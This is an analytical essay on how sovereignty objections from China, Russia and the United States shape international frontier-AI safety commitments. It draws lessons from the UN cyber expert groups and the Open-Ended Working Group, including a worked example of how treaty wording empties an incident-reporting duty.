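# Can International AI Safety Commitments Survive Sovereignty Objections to Oversight?

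## What states mean by sovereignty, and how a commitment is judged

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Governments have negotiated over its dangers at summits, in UN bodies and in bilateral talks. Much of that negotiation has been about sovereignty, which in international law means a state's supreme authority within its own territory and its independence from any higher power. The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of all member states, and it bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

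States agree that AI is dangerous far more readily than they agree to let anyone check what they do about it. In March 2024 all 193 members of the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution, drafted by the United States, calling for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Eighteen months later the Security Council debated AI. According to the UN transcript, Russia's representative warned that an unchecked AI race could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity, and closed by asking for respect for state sovereignty. China's vice-minister wanted AI kept under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, speaking for a new administration, rejected international control of AI. Panama's foreign minister called for independent auditing of AI systems, but Russia, China and the United States did not offer their own models for it.

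Washington's position was odder still. A day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI-enabled system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The same government thus wanted to use AI to verify a weapons treaty but wanted no international authority over AI itself.

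### Verification, incident reporting, evaluation

Commitments on frontier AI come in three kinds, and each asks a state to give up something different.

Verification is any process that gives one party confidence that another is keeping a rule, based on evidence it does not have to take on trust. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it typically works by detecting violations. On-site inspection is the clearest example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, would let any party request a "challenge inspection" of any facility on another party's territory to resolve doubts about compliance. A government could request one if it suspected a rival of training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart emphasise this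 kind of access because many of the technical tools that might replace it do not yet work.

Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling others about a serious failure or misuse of a system. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight places with no incident-reporting duty, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Where a duty exists, it requires an actor to report on what that actor controls, and no law in the survey requires anyone to read different developers' reports together. An international commitment would have to go further and ensure that news of an incident reaches other countries.

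Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour. The developer, a government or a third party may do it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the federal government their models before public release, so that officials could check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* notes that companies do this voluntarily. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contrasts evaluation with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, whose inspectors deal in measurable quantities.

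A state can run evaluations entirely at home, with its own staff and under its own secrecy laws. Incident reporting requires it to share information with outsiders. Verification requires it to let outsiders in, or at least to give them evidence that it did not choose. Resistance would probably increase in that order, and increase further when a commitment combines these measures, as when a treaty requires both evaluation before release and proof that it happened.

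### Five objections under one word

A sovereignty objection is a refusal of outside oversight on the ground that the matter is for the state alone to decide. Diplomats raise it to express at least five different complaints, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The oldest meaning of sovereignty is non-interference in internal affairs. On this view, how a government licenses, tests or punishes an AI company is a domestic matter, like how it runs its schools, and foreigners have no standing to raise it. The usual reply is that the effects cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a state that takes precautions alone weakens its own AI industry and still faces the hazards of other states' systems. If that is right, a state has a legitimate interest in how its neighbours test AI, as it does in the safety of a reactor upstream, and the remaining dispute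 is over how much of that testing outsiders need to see.

A more practical complaint is that inspection can amount to espionage. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn a good deal about the models it is training, including military ones. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accept this point. They write that an ideal scheme would show each side that the other is keeping the rules while protecting the most important secrets of both, and they concede that a method good enough for traffic statistics may be useless for state secrets. One response is to have the state disclose less. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out a scheme for notifying legislatures about offensive operations by autonomous systems, which requires only confirmation that an internal review took place and what it concluded,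 without the evidence. This addresses the fear of spying, but the less a government discloses, the more the recipient has to take on trust, which verification is meant to avoid.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over the servers, cables, companies and data in its territory. An inspection need not infringe it if the state consents, but control from abroad does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks remote disablement of chips among the strongest ways to enforce AI rules and among the most politically objectionable, because it would concentrate control in a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States. The IAEA, by comparison, works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

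A government might accept all of that, admit inspectors, and still refuse to let anyone else write its rules. It would be defending its freedom to choose, which matters especially in AI because views of the technology's risks and benefits change so fast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states will probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out, and that they are more likely to violate one that leaves them too little sovereignty. An exit clause addresses this objection better than a longer argument about risk.

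The last objection, equality, is that a small group of countries makes rules for everyone else. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". In the Security Council debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for more oversight, in the form of a global framework to limit the power of the few countries and companies that dominate the field. A government that raises this objection sincerely ought to accept from a universal body a duty it would refuse from a small group, which makes equality the easiest of the five objections to test.

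### China, Russia and the United States in their own words

China has the most developed doctrine of sovereignty. Its core is in the government's *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (Xinhua, 2017), which says that countries should respect one another's right to choose their own path of cyber development and model of regulation, that governments may make policy and law "with no foreign interference", and that all states should take part in international rule-making as equals.

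Four years later, *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2021) gave a more legal version, defining cyber sovereignty as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, organisations, activities and data within its territory. It derives from this the rights of independence, equality, jurisdiction and defence, as well as duties. Under these duties, a state commits a wrongful act under international law if it enters another's information infrastructure without permission or uses such technology to spy. The doctrine makes access depend on consent, so it does not forbid a Chinese government from inviting AI inspectors. China also claims jurisdiction over some activities abroad that have a "genuine and substantial connection" to it, so the doctrine is not purely defensive. China Daily (2024) published a later edition,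 *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, with an annex on how other countries practise cyber sovereignty.

In July 2026 China widened its claim to sovereignty in a position paper submitted to the first plenary meeting of the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN body on state conduct in cyberspace. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, presented digital sovereignty as "another important principle after cyber sovereignty" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper*, 2026). *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) affirms every country's right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI technologies, products and services, with nobody "forced to take sides". Cyber sovereignty was authority over what lies inside a country's border, and digital sovereignty adds the freedom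 to choose what to bring across it. The paper also criticizes deliberately severed supply chains and technological monopoly, so this addition seems to be a response to American export controls and to American pressure on third countries over Chinese equipment.

The position paper also calls on countries to promote global standards and a system for testing large AI models and assessing their level of risk. This is compatible with the paper's assertion of digital sovereignty, because a common standard leaves open who runs the tests, who sees the results and what happens to a model that fails. China could apply such a standard at home, under its own law, without giving up any sovereignty. Its earlier plan, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is similar. It proposes a risk-testing system, shared threat information and an emergency response mechanism,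 and it lists respect for sovereignty among its guiding principles, but it includes no deadline, inspector or named recipient for any of these measures.

Russia's doctrine of sovereignty covers information as well as the networks that carry it. Its main text is a proposed treaty, the Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* on international information security, which Russia sent to the Secretary-General together with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria under the *Letter dated 15 May 2023* (2023). The treaty would give each state a sovereign right to secure its national information space and to manage its "information and cultural space" under its own legislation. Its list of threats includes content that harms a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

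Russia's concept for the convention provides for a mechanism to verify that states carry it out, under UN auspices and with respect above all for sovereign equality. But its examples are permanent bodies open to all parties and regular review conferences, which need not involve inspections, and it leaves the specific parameters to the treaty negotiations. In the Security Council in 2025, Russia's representative appealed to equality instead, calling the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris restricted formats and asking "who will decide what is responsible use and what is not?" He welcomed the new UN forums on AI, provided that they respect state sovereignty and that AI developers comply with national laws.

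The United States takes the bluntest position. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," Kratsios told the Security Council on 24 September 2025, and he described the "independence and sovereignty of nations" as part of the better path. AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, while the summit's joint declaration was still to come. This went further than his earlier objection to centralised control. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance must be local, and warned countries against multilateral schemes that amount to "purely symbolic" gestures or to "a sacrifice of national self-determination".

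Read strictly, that sentence rules out any international commitment on AI, because a commitment that binds nobody would count as symbolic and one that binds would count as a sacrifice. The administration has been less strict in practice. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the White House was highly sceptical of supranational bodies but was discussing coordination with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and had not settled how far to go. Washington objects most consistently to a standing authority above the state.

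Kratsios also used "sovereignty" in a commercial sense. He said in New Delhi that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people, and that the United States would help by exporting American systems that the buyer then controls. China tells the same buyers that sovereignty means freedom to pick any supplier. Neither claim has much to do with inspection, so readers of diplomatic texts need to distinguish them from sovereignty claims that do.

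India and the European governments mostly use "sovereignty" in this sense of capability. India funds home-grown models for Indian languages as "sovereign AI", and European leaders speak of technological sovereignty when they mean less dependence on American and Asian suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on export controls and the limits of national AI capability, also deals with sovereignty in this sense. EU members have handed much of their AI rule-making to common institutions. That would be a loss of self-determination by the standard Kratsios set in New Delhi, but European governments describe it as a way of regaining control.

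### Accepted, refused, emptied

A signature therefore settles little. Three tests sort what a state has done with a proposed commitment.

A state has accepted a commitment if it has agreed to a text that names a duty and there is some evidence that it performs that duty. The text should specify who must do what, for whom and by when. The evidence can be modest, such as a report filed, a contact point named or an inspector admitted. The commitment need not be legally binding, since a state may keep a voluntary norm while breaking a treaty. Much of what states have agreed about conduct in cyberspace consists of such norms, which are political agreements without legal force.

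A state has refused if it voted against the commitment, declined to sign, blocked it or publicly rejected it. Refusal is easy to see and sometimes more honest than acceptance.

A state has emptied a commitment if it agreed to the text, but the wording or the lack of a body to check compliance leaves it with nothing it must do. The judgement covers one state and one duty at a time, because a government can accept an agreement's reporting clause and empty its inspection clause. Each of the nine cases that follow ends with such a judgement, made by the same standard for China, Russia and the United States.

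Six devices account for most of the ways a commitment is emptied of force. "Voluntary" makes the act optional. One example is the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that because states choose whether to join it, those that cause the most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections. "As appropriate" leaves the occasion to the state's discretion, and "in accordance with national law" lets a domestic statute override the promise. A subtler device is a threshold that each state judges for itself. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* considers a government that must notify once it has determined that an operation meets a certain level, and that never makes the determination. It concludes that nobody can close this gap from inside the notification rule. The remaining devices are the absence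 of any body to check compliance, and deferral to later talks, which is how Russia's concept handles the details of verification.

An invented clause on incident reporting shows the devices at work. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Wording | What a party still owes |
|---|---|
| Each Party shall report every serious frontier AI incident to the Secretariat within 72 hours and shall admit the Secretariat's inspectors. | A report on every serious incident, by a deadline, which outsiders can check. |
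| Each Party shall, **in accordance with its national law**, report every serious frontier AI incident to the Secretariat within 72 hours and shall admit the Secretariat's inspectors. | The same, unless one of its own laws, such as a secrecy act, forbids it. |
| Each Party shall, in accordance with its national law, report every frontier AI incident **that it considers serious** to the Secretariat within 72 hours and shall admit the Secretariat's inspectors. | A report on the incidents it chooses to call serious. |
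| Each Party shall, in accordance with its national law, report every frontier AI incident that it considers serious **to the other Parties** within 72 hours. | The same, with no secretariat or inspector to notice what it left out. |
| Each Party shall, in accordance with its national law, report frontier AI incidents that it considers serious to the other Parties **as appropriate**. | A report when it thinks one fitting. |
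| Each Party may, **on a voluntary basis** and in accordance with its national law, report frontier AI incidents that it considers serious to the other Parties as appropriate. | Nothing. |
| The Parties **will consider at a later meeting** how each Party may, on a voluntary basis and in accordance with its national law, report frontier AI incidents that it considers serious to the other Parties as appropriate. | Nothing, and even the invitation to report has moved to another day. |

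A negotiator could defend each edit on its own. Many treaties that work contain the words "in accordance with national law". The edit in the third row does the most damage for its size. The clause still has "shall", a 72-hour deadline and inspectors, so a minister could present it as a binding duty. Yet a government that wants to stay silent need only decide that nothing serious has happened, and an inspector who disagrees cannot point to a breach.

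## The UN expert groups on cyber conduct, 2004 to 2021

The longest series of such clauses comes from the UN's Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) on cyber conduct, six of which met between 2004 and 2021. Like AI negotiators, they dealt with a technology that has civilian and military uses, is mostly in private hands, and can be misused in ways that are easy to hide and hard to trace. Four of the six groups agreed on a report, but none of the reports gave anyone outside a government the job of checking that government's conduct.

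### How a group works

The General Assembly asks for a group, and the Secretary-General appoints experts from a limited number of states, seeking geographical balance. The first group had 15 members, and by 2016 the number had risen to 25, about one in eight UN member states. The five permanent members of the Security Council have sat on every group, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), a legal critique of the process. The later groups met for four one-week sessions and sent their findings to the Assembly, which can call on all states to follow them.

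The groups' members were called experts, but they often held senior policy posts at home, as Tikk and Kerttunen (2023) point out in *Parabasis*, a history of the talks. Andrey Krutskikh, who sat for Russia in the groups of 2015 and 2017, was the Russian president's special representative on information security. Michele Markoff, the American member of both groups, was the State Department's deputy coordinator for cyber issues.

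The groups report by consensus, so any member can block a report. Members have a reason not to, because blocking a report over one sentence also loses the sentences they support. They usually settle disagreements with wording that each side can interpret in its own way. In the 2015 group, Western members wanted a reference to self-defence against cyberattack and others refused. The members agreed to note "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law". The UN Charter uses the words "inherent right" only in Article 51, on self-defence, so Western states can read the phrase as a reference to that article, while a state such as Cuba can truthfully reply that the phrase does not mention it.

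States without a seat have also objected to being left out. Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, complained in October 2017 that nobody had considered a request by developing countries to join the latest group, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *With ‘Dark Side of Innovation’ on Horizon* (2017). The group's small size gave this equality objection some force.

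### The first four groups

Russia began the process in 1998, when it submitted a draft resolution on information security to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Over the next few years it pressed for a legal ban on "information weapons", which it defined to cover both attacks on a state's computers and mass manipulation of its population. Tikk and Kerttunen think that Russia wanted to offset the American lead in military technology and keep control of information at home. The United States called general principles premature. The United Kingdom said that the law of armed conflict already governed such weapons and that a treaty would threaten the free flow of information. The first group, which met in 2004 and 2005, could not reconcile these positions and ended without agreement. Its chair said that, even with interpreters, the members "spoke different languages"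 on the essential issues.

After the cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia, the second group agreed on a modest report in 2010. The experts called for more dialogue on norms, exchanges of national views on the use of cyber means in conflict, and help for states with weak defences.

In 2013 the third group reached a bargain that has held ever since. Russia still wanted a treaty but went along with the American and British view that existing law was enough. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2013) accordingly states in paragraph 19 that international law, and the Charter in particular, "is applicable and is essential to maintaining peace and stability". Paragraph 20 adds that "State sovereignty and international norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to what states do with information and communications technologies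 (ICTs, the UN's term for digital systems) and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory.

The two paragraphs are consistent, since sovereignty is part of international law, but they suit different governments. The United States could cite the first against a state that attacks computers abroad, and China and Russia could cite the second against anyone who tells them how to run networks at home. The 15 governments, which included these three, probably would not have agreed to either paragraph alone.

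The 2013 group also recommended that states share more information about cyber incidents, but it did not specify what they should share, when, or with whom. It said that states providing information on their national policies and strategies would decide how much to provide.

In June 2015 a group of 20 states produced a report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), that repeats the 2013 language on law and sovereignty and adds 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms". In December the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to be guided by them, according to a fact sheet on the Cyber Policy Portal. Grigsby (2015) noted in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the US government had been promoting these norms and that much of the surrounding text was recycled.

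### Four commitments from 2015

The best-known norm protects critical infrastructure, such as the power and water systems the public depends on. It says that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its use. Because the norm covers only activity that international law already forbids, it adds little protection, and a government that believes its operation is lawful will also believe that it is complying with the norm.

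Another norm covers requests for help. If hackers using servers in one country attack hospitals in a second, the second country may ask the first to stop the traffic, and the first should respond to "appropriate" requests, "taking into account due regard for sovereignty". This is the closest the norms come to incident reporting between governments, and it applies only when the victim asks. Under a separate norm, a government that discovers foreign hackers using servers in its country should take reasonable steps against them, but it need not warn their target.

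The experts said that states should "encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in, and share information about remedies. They did not specify who should receive the reports. Since September 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and it restricts sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners. In the United States an interagency panel decides case by case whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw that government agencies have found or keep it for intelligence work. Russia's technical control agency publishes a database of known flaws. All three governments can claim to follow the norm, though none has promised to report flaws to another government.

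The experts put the fourth commitment, that accusations against states "should be substantiated", in their chapter on law, though it is often counted among the norms, and they only "noted" it. They added that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to prove that the state was behind it. Russian officials press hardest for accusations to be substantiated. Lyukmanov (2022), in *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security*, accused Washington of promoting "political attribution" and complained of "unfounded allegations". Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, stated the American view in November 2016, that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds to an attack. States have not agreed how much evidence would be enough or who would examine it.

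### The failure of 2017

The fifth group, which had 25 members and was chaired by Karsten Geier of Germany, held its last session from 19 to 23 June 2017. The official account, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017), is five pages long and is mostly a list of members. It records that they considered several drafts, one of them on the final day, without reaching consensus, but it does not identify who objected. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, Geier kept the group open and circulated a revised text in July, but the members did not agree on that either.

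Two experts published their reasons on 23 June. The Cuban thought the final draft went too far, and the American thought it did not go far enough.

The 2016-2017 group disagreed over paragraph 34 of its draft, which covered countermeasures, self-defence and the law of war, according to the European Society of International Law's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. Rodríguez (2017), in *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session*, objected that the paragraph would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and legitimise punishment by states "claiming to be victims". He called the result the "Law of the Jungle". Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, wanted "clear and direct statements" on the same three subjects and found the draft insufficient. She concluded that those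 who would not affirm the rules believed they were free to act in cyberspace without limits.

The draft probably contained another phrase that each side could interpret as it wished, but this time neither side would accept it. Just Security describes one passage as a veiled reference to countermeasures. Markoff blamed "a few participants", and Just Security names Cuba and, from unconfirmed reports, Russia and China. But Markoff also said that a report without a clear position would have sent a destabilising signal, so she too preferred no report to the draft.

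#### Self-defence

The Charter lets a state that suffers an "armed attack" use force without waiting for the Security Council. Western states argue that this right applies whatever the weapon, as the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) said in 1996. If hackers open a dam and drown a town, they kill people just as a bombing would. Markoff added that stating the law also restrains the victim, because other states then know what a lawful response looks like.

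The objectors' best argument is that cyberattacks are hard to trace. Hackers can route an attack through several innocent countries, and the 2015 group had accepted that an attack's apparent origin may not prove who launched it. Only a few intelligence services can identify the source with much confidence, and they seldom disclose their evidence. Without an agreed way to establish the facts, a right to strike back would in practice belong to the states with the best intelligence services. Cuba later raised this objection when it rejected punitive force by states that claim to be victims of "unverified" attacks.

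PIR Center's *International Security Today* (2022) describes Russia's view that the Security Council should decide whether an information attack counts as an armed attack. If the Council recognised it as one, the victim could then defend itself. The weakness is that Russia could veto any finding against itself.

#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. One example is disabling the foreign server an attack is coming from. Just Security argues that the law already guards against abuse, because a state that hits the wrong target breaks the law itself, even if its mistake was reasonable. That is a fair reply to the fear of false accusation, but someone still has to establish that the state hit the wrong target.

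#### The law of war

The objectors had the weaker case on this point. Rodríguez said that applying the law of war to cyber operations would legitimise war in cyberspace, but that law binds both sides however the war began, and it exists largely to protect civilians. China, Russia and Cuba have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges its parties to check that new weapons comply with that law. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that some states still hold that merely discussing the subject amounts to accepting armed conflict in cyberspace. But the experts had already agreed in 2015 that a number of states were building military cyber capabilities, so avoiding the subject was not stopping states from preparing for such conflict.

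The Cipher Brief's *Geopolitics Eclipses International Law* calls the objectors' positions politically reasonable but not legal ones, which seems right. The objectors had identified a real gap, the lack of anyone to establish the facts, but they did not ask for it to be filled. Rodríguez wanted a binding treaty and a working group open to all states, and he did not mention investigators. Western governments were no keener on investigators. Just Security argues that states will never surrender their authority to respond to an attack to multilateral procedures. Cuba and the United States were both making claims of sovereignty, Cuba to be free from punishment based on another state's accusation, and the United States to decide for itself who had attacked it.

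### The sixth group, 2019 to 2021

In 2018 the General Assembly set up both a sixth expert group, which the United States sponsored, and Russia's alternative, an Open-Ended Working Group for all member states. The experts reached consensus in May 2021. Their report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021), notes that the law of war applies only in armed conflict, and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". This answers almost every point Rodríguez made, although Cuba had no seat in the group.

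The 2021 report referred to self-defence only indirectly, as the 2015 report had. A separate compendium was useful for other legal questions because each government could publish its own view there without anyone's consent. The experts also wrote several pages of guidance on the 11 norms. For instance, a state notified of an attack from its territory should acknowledge the notice, but doing so does not mean that it agrees with the contents. The guidance also leaves each state to determine which of its own systems are critical.

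### Can a hacker violate sovereignty?

The 2015 and 2021 expert groups repeated the 2013 report's sentence on sovereignty without settling what it forbids. Suppose one state's hackers enter another's ministry network, delete some files and leave. They have used no force and coerced nobody. Whether this breaks international law depends on whether sovereignty is itself a rule or only a principle from which narrower rules follow.

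Jeremy Wright, then the UK's Attorney General, took the second view in a speech in May 2018. He accepted that international law prohibits coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but saw no further rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. The best argument for this view is that intelligence services, including those of governments that complain about it, enter foreign networks every day. A broad rule would also prohibit operations to shut down criminals' servers abroad. The Pentagon's general counsel leaned toward the same view in 2020.

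France and the Netherlands took the opposite position in 2019, and Germany followed in 2021. China's doctrine is stricter than most and treats unauthorised entry into another state's information infrastructure as a wrongful act. These governments can point out that physical trespass needs no coercion to be unlawful. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping its waters for mines without permission, although Britain pleaded that it was collecting evidence. Thomas Fitschen, a German diplomat, told the First Committee in 2017 that a power plant stopped by a cyber operation is in a country, not in cyberspace.

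The British argument seems to describe what spies do better than what states think they are allowed to do to each other. The difference could matter a good deal for AI, because a government that suspected a rival of secretly training a forbidden model might hack into the data centre to check. That could be lawful on the British view. It would probably be unlawful on the French and Chinese views, under which the government would need the rival's consent to inspect the site lawfully.

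### Did the norms change conduct?

The General Assembly endorsed the 2015 norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv in December 2016, two weeks after the fifth group's second session. On 27 June 2017, four days after that group's last session ended, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies, ports and hospitals around the world. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over all three attacks, but Russia denies responsibility.

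The infrastructure norm covers only operations that are contrary to international law, and a power grid can be a lawful target in an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had arguably been in one since 2014, but Russia denied being a party to it, so it could not argue that the grid was a lawful target without contradicting that denial.

Two years after NotPetya, the New York Times reported that the US military had placed code inside Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in February 2025 the American delegate accused China of "pre-positioning" in critical infrastructure around the world, and China's delegate asked the United States to promise that it had never done the same. Hidden code that waits for an order falls outside the wording of the norm because it has not yet damaged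 or impaired anything, though finding it in a power station would be very worrying.

The norms may still have had some effect, since a government that decided against an attack would not announce it. But the known cases show little sign of restraint, and defenders of the norms usually argue instead that norms let states identify a breach. The 2015 experts made a similar point, writing that norms allow the international community to assess what states do and intend. RUSI's contributors note that France cited violations of the norms the first time it publicly attributed cyberattacks to another state, and that Czechia has done the same. The accuser can then cite a text that the accused state's own expert approved.

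Weber (2025), in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions*, observes that Western states have largely refused to apply international law to real incidents, even while insisting that it applies. Instead, they usually accuse others of breaking a norm, which has no legal consequences. These accusations still come from the victim or its allies.

### Proposals for an attribution body

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is the closest equivalent to verification in this field. No GGE report proposed a body to do it. The 2021 group came nearest when it encouraged the victim and the suspected state to consult, and suggested that future UN work "could also consider" how to foster exchanges of practice on attribution.

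Outsiders made bolder proposals. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an independent organisation, which he compared to the IAEA, to investigate cyberattacks by states and publish the evidence. A few months later the RAND Corporation, in a study that Microsoft had commissioned, proposed a consortium of technical experts and companies that would exclude governments, reasoning that states would bring their disputes into it. No government took up either idea. Tikk and Kerttunen record that Microsoft gathered more than 40 companies behind a pledge to protect users. In 2019 the company also helped found the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which tracks attacks and their victims but has no mandate from states.

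The proposals had weaknesses. A private body could not compel anyone to hand over a server, and it would lack the intercepted communications on which governments often rely. But governments' interests did more to prevent the proposals from being adopted. Governments that can trace attacks prefer to choose when to accuse and what to reveal, and those that launch attacks do not want to be judged. Security companies also publish attributions. In July 2025 Microsoft blamed Chinese state-linked hackers, among others, for mass break-ins through a flaw in its SharePoint software. Microsoft was well informed about the break-ins but not entirely impartial, because the flaw was in its own product.

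### What China, Russia and the United States accepted

All three states agreed to spare infrastructure and to answer requests for help, but they have stripped both commitments of substance. The exception for lawful operations, the word "appropriate" and the absence of any body to check compliance leave them with nothing they must do. Russia's conduct is the worst on the public record, but the other two could use the same wording to excuse theirs just as easily. The three also stripped the recommendation to share information about incidents of substance, since it names no recipient or deadline.

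The duty to substantiate accusations has been no more effective. American prosecutors sometimes publish detailed evidence, but the US government denies that it has to. China and Russia demand proof from their accusers but have not offered to let anyone else judge it. No group proposed an attribution body to verify accusations, so none of the three countries had to accept or refuse one there.

The vulnerability norm is the only one of the four that all three have both agreed to and acted on. It is also the one that a government can carry out at home while deciding for itself what to tell foreigners, as it can with evaluations of AI models. Similarly, the 2021 group suggested that states consider independent certification of the security of digital products, with the certifiers at the national level.

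## The Open-Ended Working Group and its directory of contacts

After the fifth expert group ended without a report in 2017, Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution in 2018 to create the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which would be open to every UN member. The United States sponsored a resolution to create a sixth expert group. Each country voted against the other's resolution, but the Assembly passed both.

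Russia had a good case for an open group and could win goodwill by supporting one. Developing countries had complained that the expert groups excluded them, and Cuba had asked for an open group at the failed session. Russia also wanted a mandate for new rules. The Assembly told the OEWG to develop the existing norms and, if necessary, "to introduce changes to them or elaborate additional rules of behaviour". Russian diplomats were still citing that mandate in the last week of talks in 2025, when they argued for legally binding measures.

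From 2019 to 2021 the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) and the expert group worked in parallel on the same subject and could have produced competing rules. Both adopted reports by consensus, the OEWG in March 2021 and the experts in May, and both endorsed the 2015 norms. The OEWG handled disagreement by moving contested proposals, including one for binding obligations, into a summary that its chair issued separately and that no state had to endorse.

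By then the Assembly had approved a second OEWG for 2021 to 2025, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. France, Egypt and others were promoting a permanent "programme of action" on cyber conduct as an alternative, and the rivalry lasted until 2023, when states agreed in principle that a single permanent body would follow. In *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a history from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) counted 3,210 spoken statements and 198 working papers over the second group's eleven sessions.

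### What the last drafts lost

The group adopted its Final Report on 11 July 2025. Gafoor had issued the last text overnight, called it a "very finely balanced package", and declined to reopen it. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the drafts with the adopted text.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | A cyber operation may be a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a non-cyber one that would be | The UN Charter's general ban on force, with no test |
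| Peaceful use | Technology for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | No "exclusively", and a call for use consistent with international law |
| Critical infrastructure | A list of sectors | No such list; each state decides what is critical |
| Checklist for carrying out the norms | Adopt it | Keep discussing it |
| New norms | Compile and circulate states' proposals | A remark that more norms could develop over time |
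| International law | A standing group on how it applies | No such group |

The EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and others supported the test for the use of force, but Gafoor removed it from the report after Russia, Cuba and Iran objected. If the test had stayed in, a country whose dam was opened by hackers could have cited a UN text that its attacker had accepted, instead of having to argue from the Charter's general ban on the use of force.

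Russia also lost text. It wanted the report to give more weight to new norms, but the recommendation to circulate proposals for them was dropped. China, Iran and Cuba had defended the word "exclusively" because they feared that a weaker phrase would make force in cyberspace look legitimate. The United States, Italy and Brazil replied that states were already using cyber operations in conflicts.

Governments on both sides of the argument over law opposed a standing group on the subject. The American delegation feared that some states would use the group to promote a treaty. The EU thought that every group should discuss law, and China thought that a separate law group would upset the balance between law and norms. The African Group, Egypt, Brazil and Russia regretted losing the group. Egypt pointed out that anything the group recommended would remain a draft until every state agreed. That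 is a good answer to the American fear, because Washington could have blocked any treaty text, but it could not have stopped other states from using the group to press for a treaty every year.

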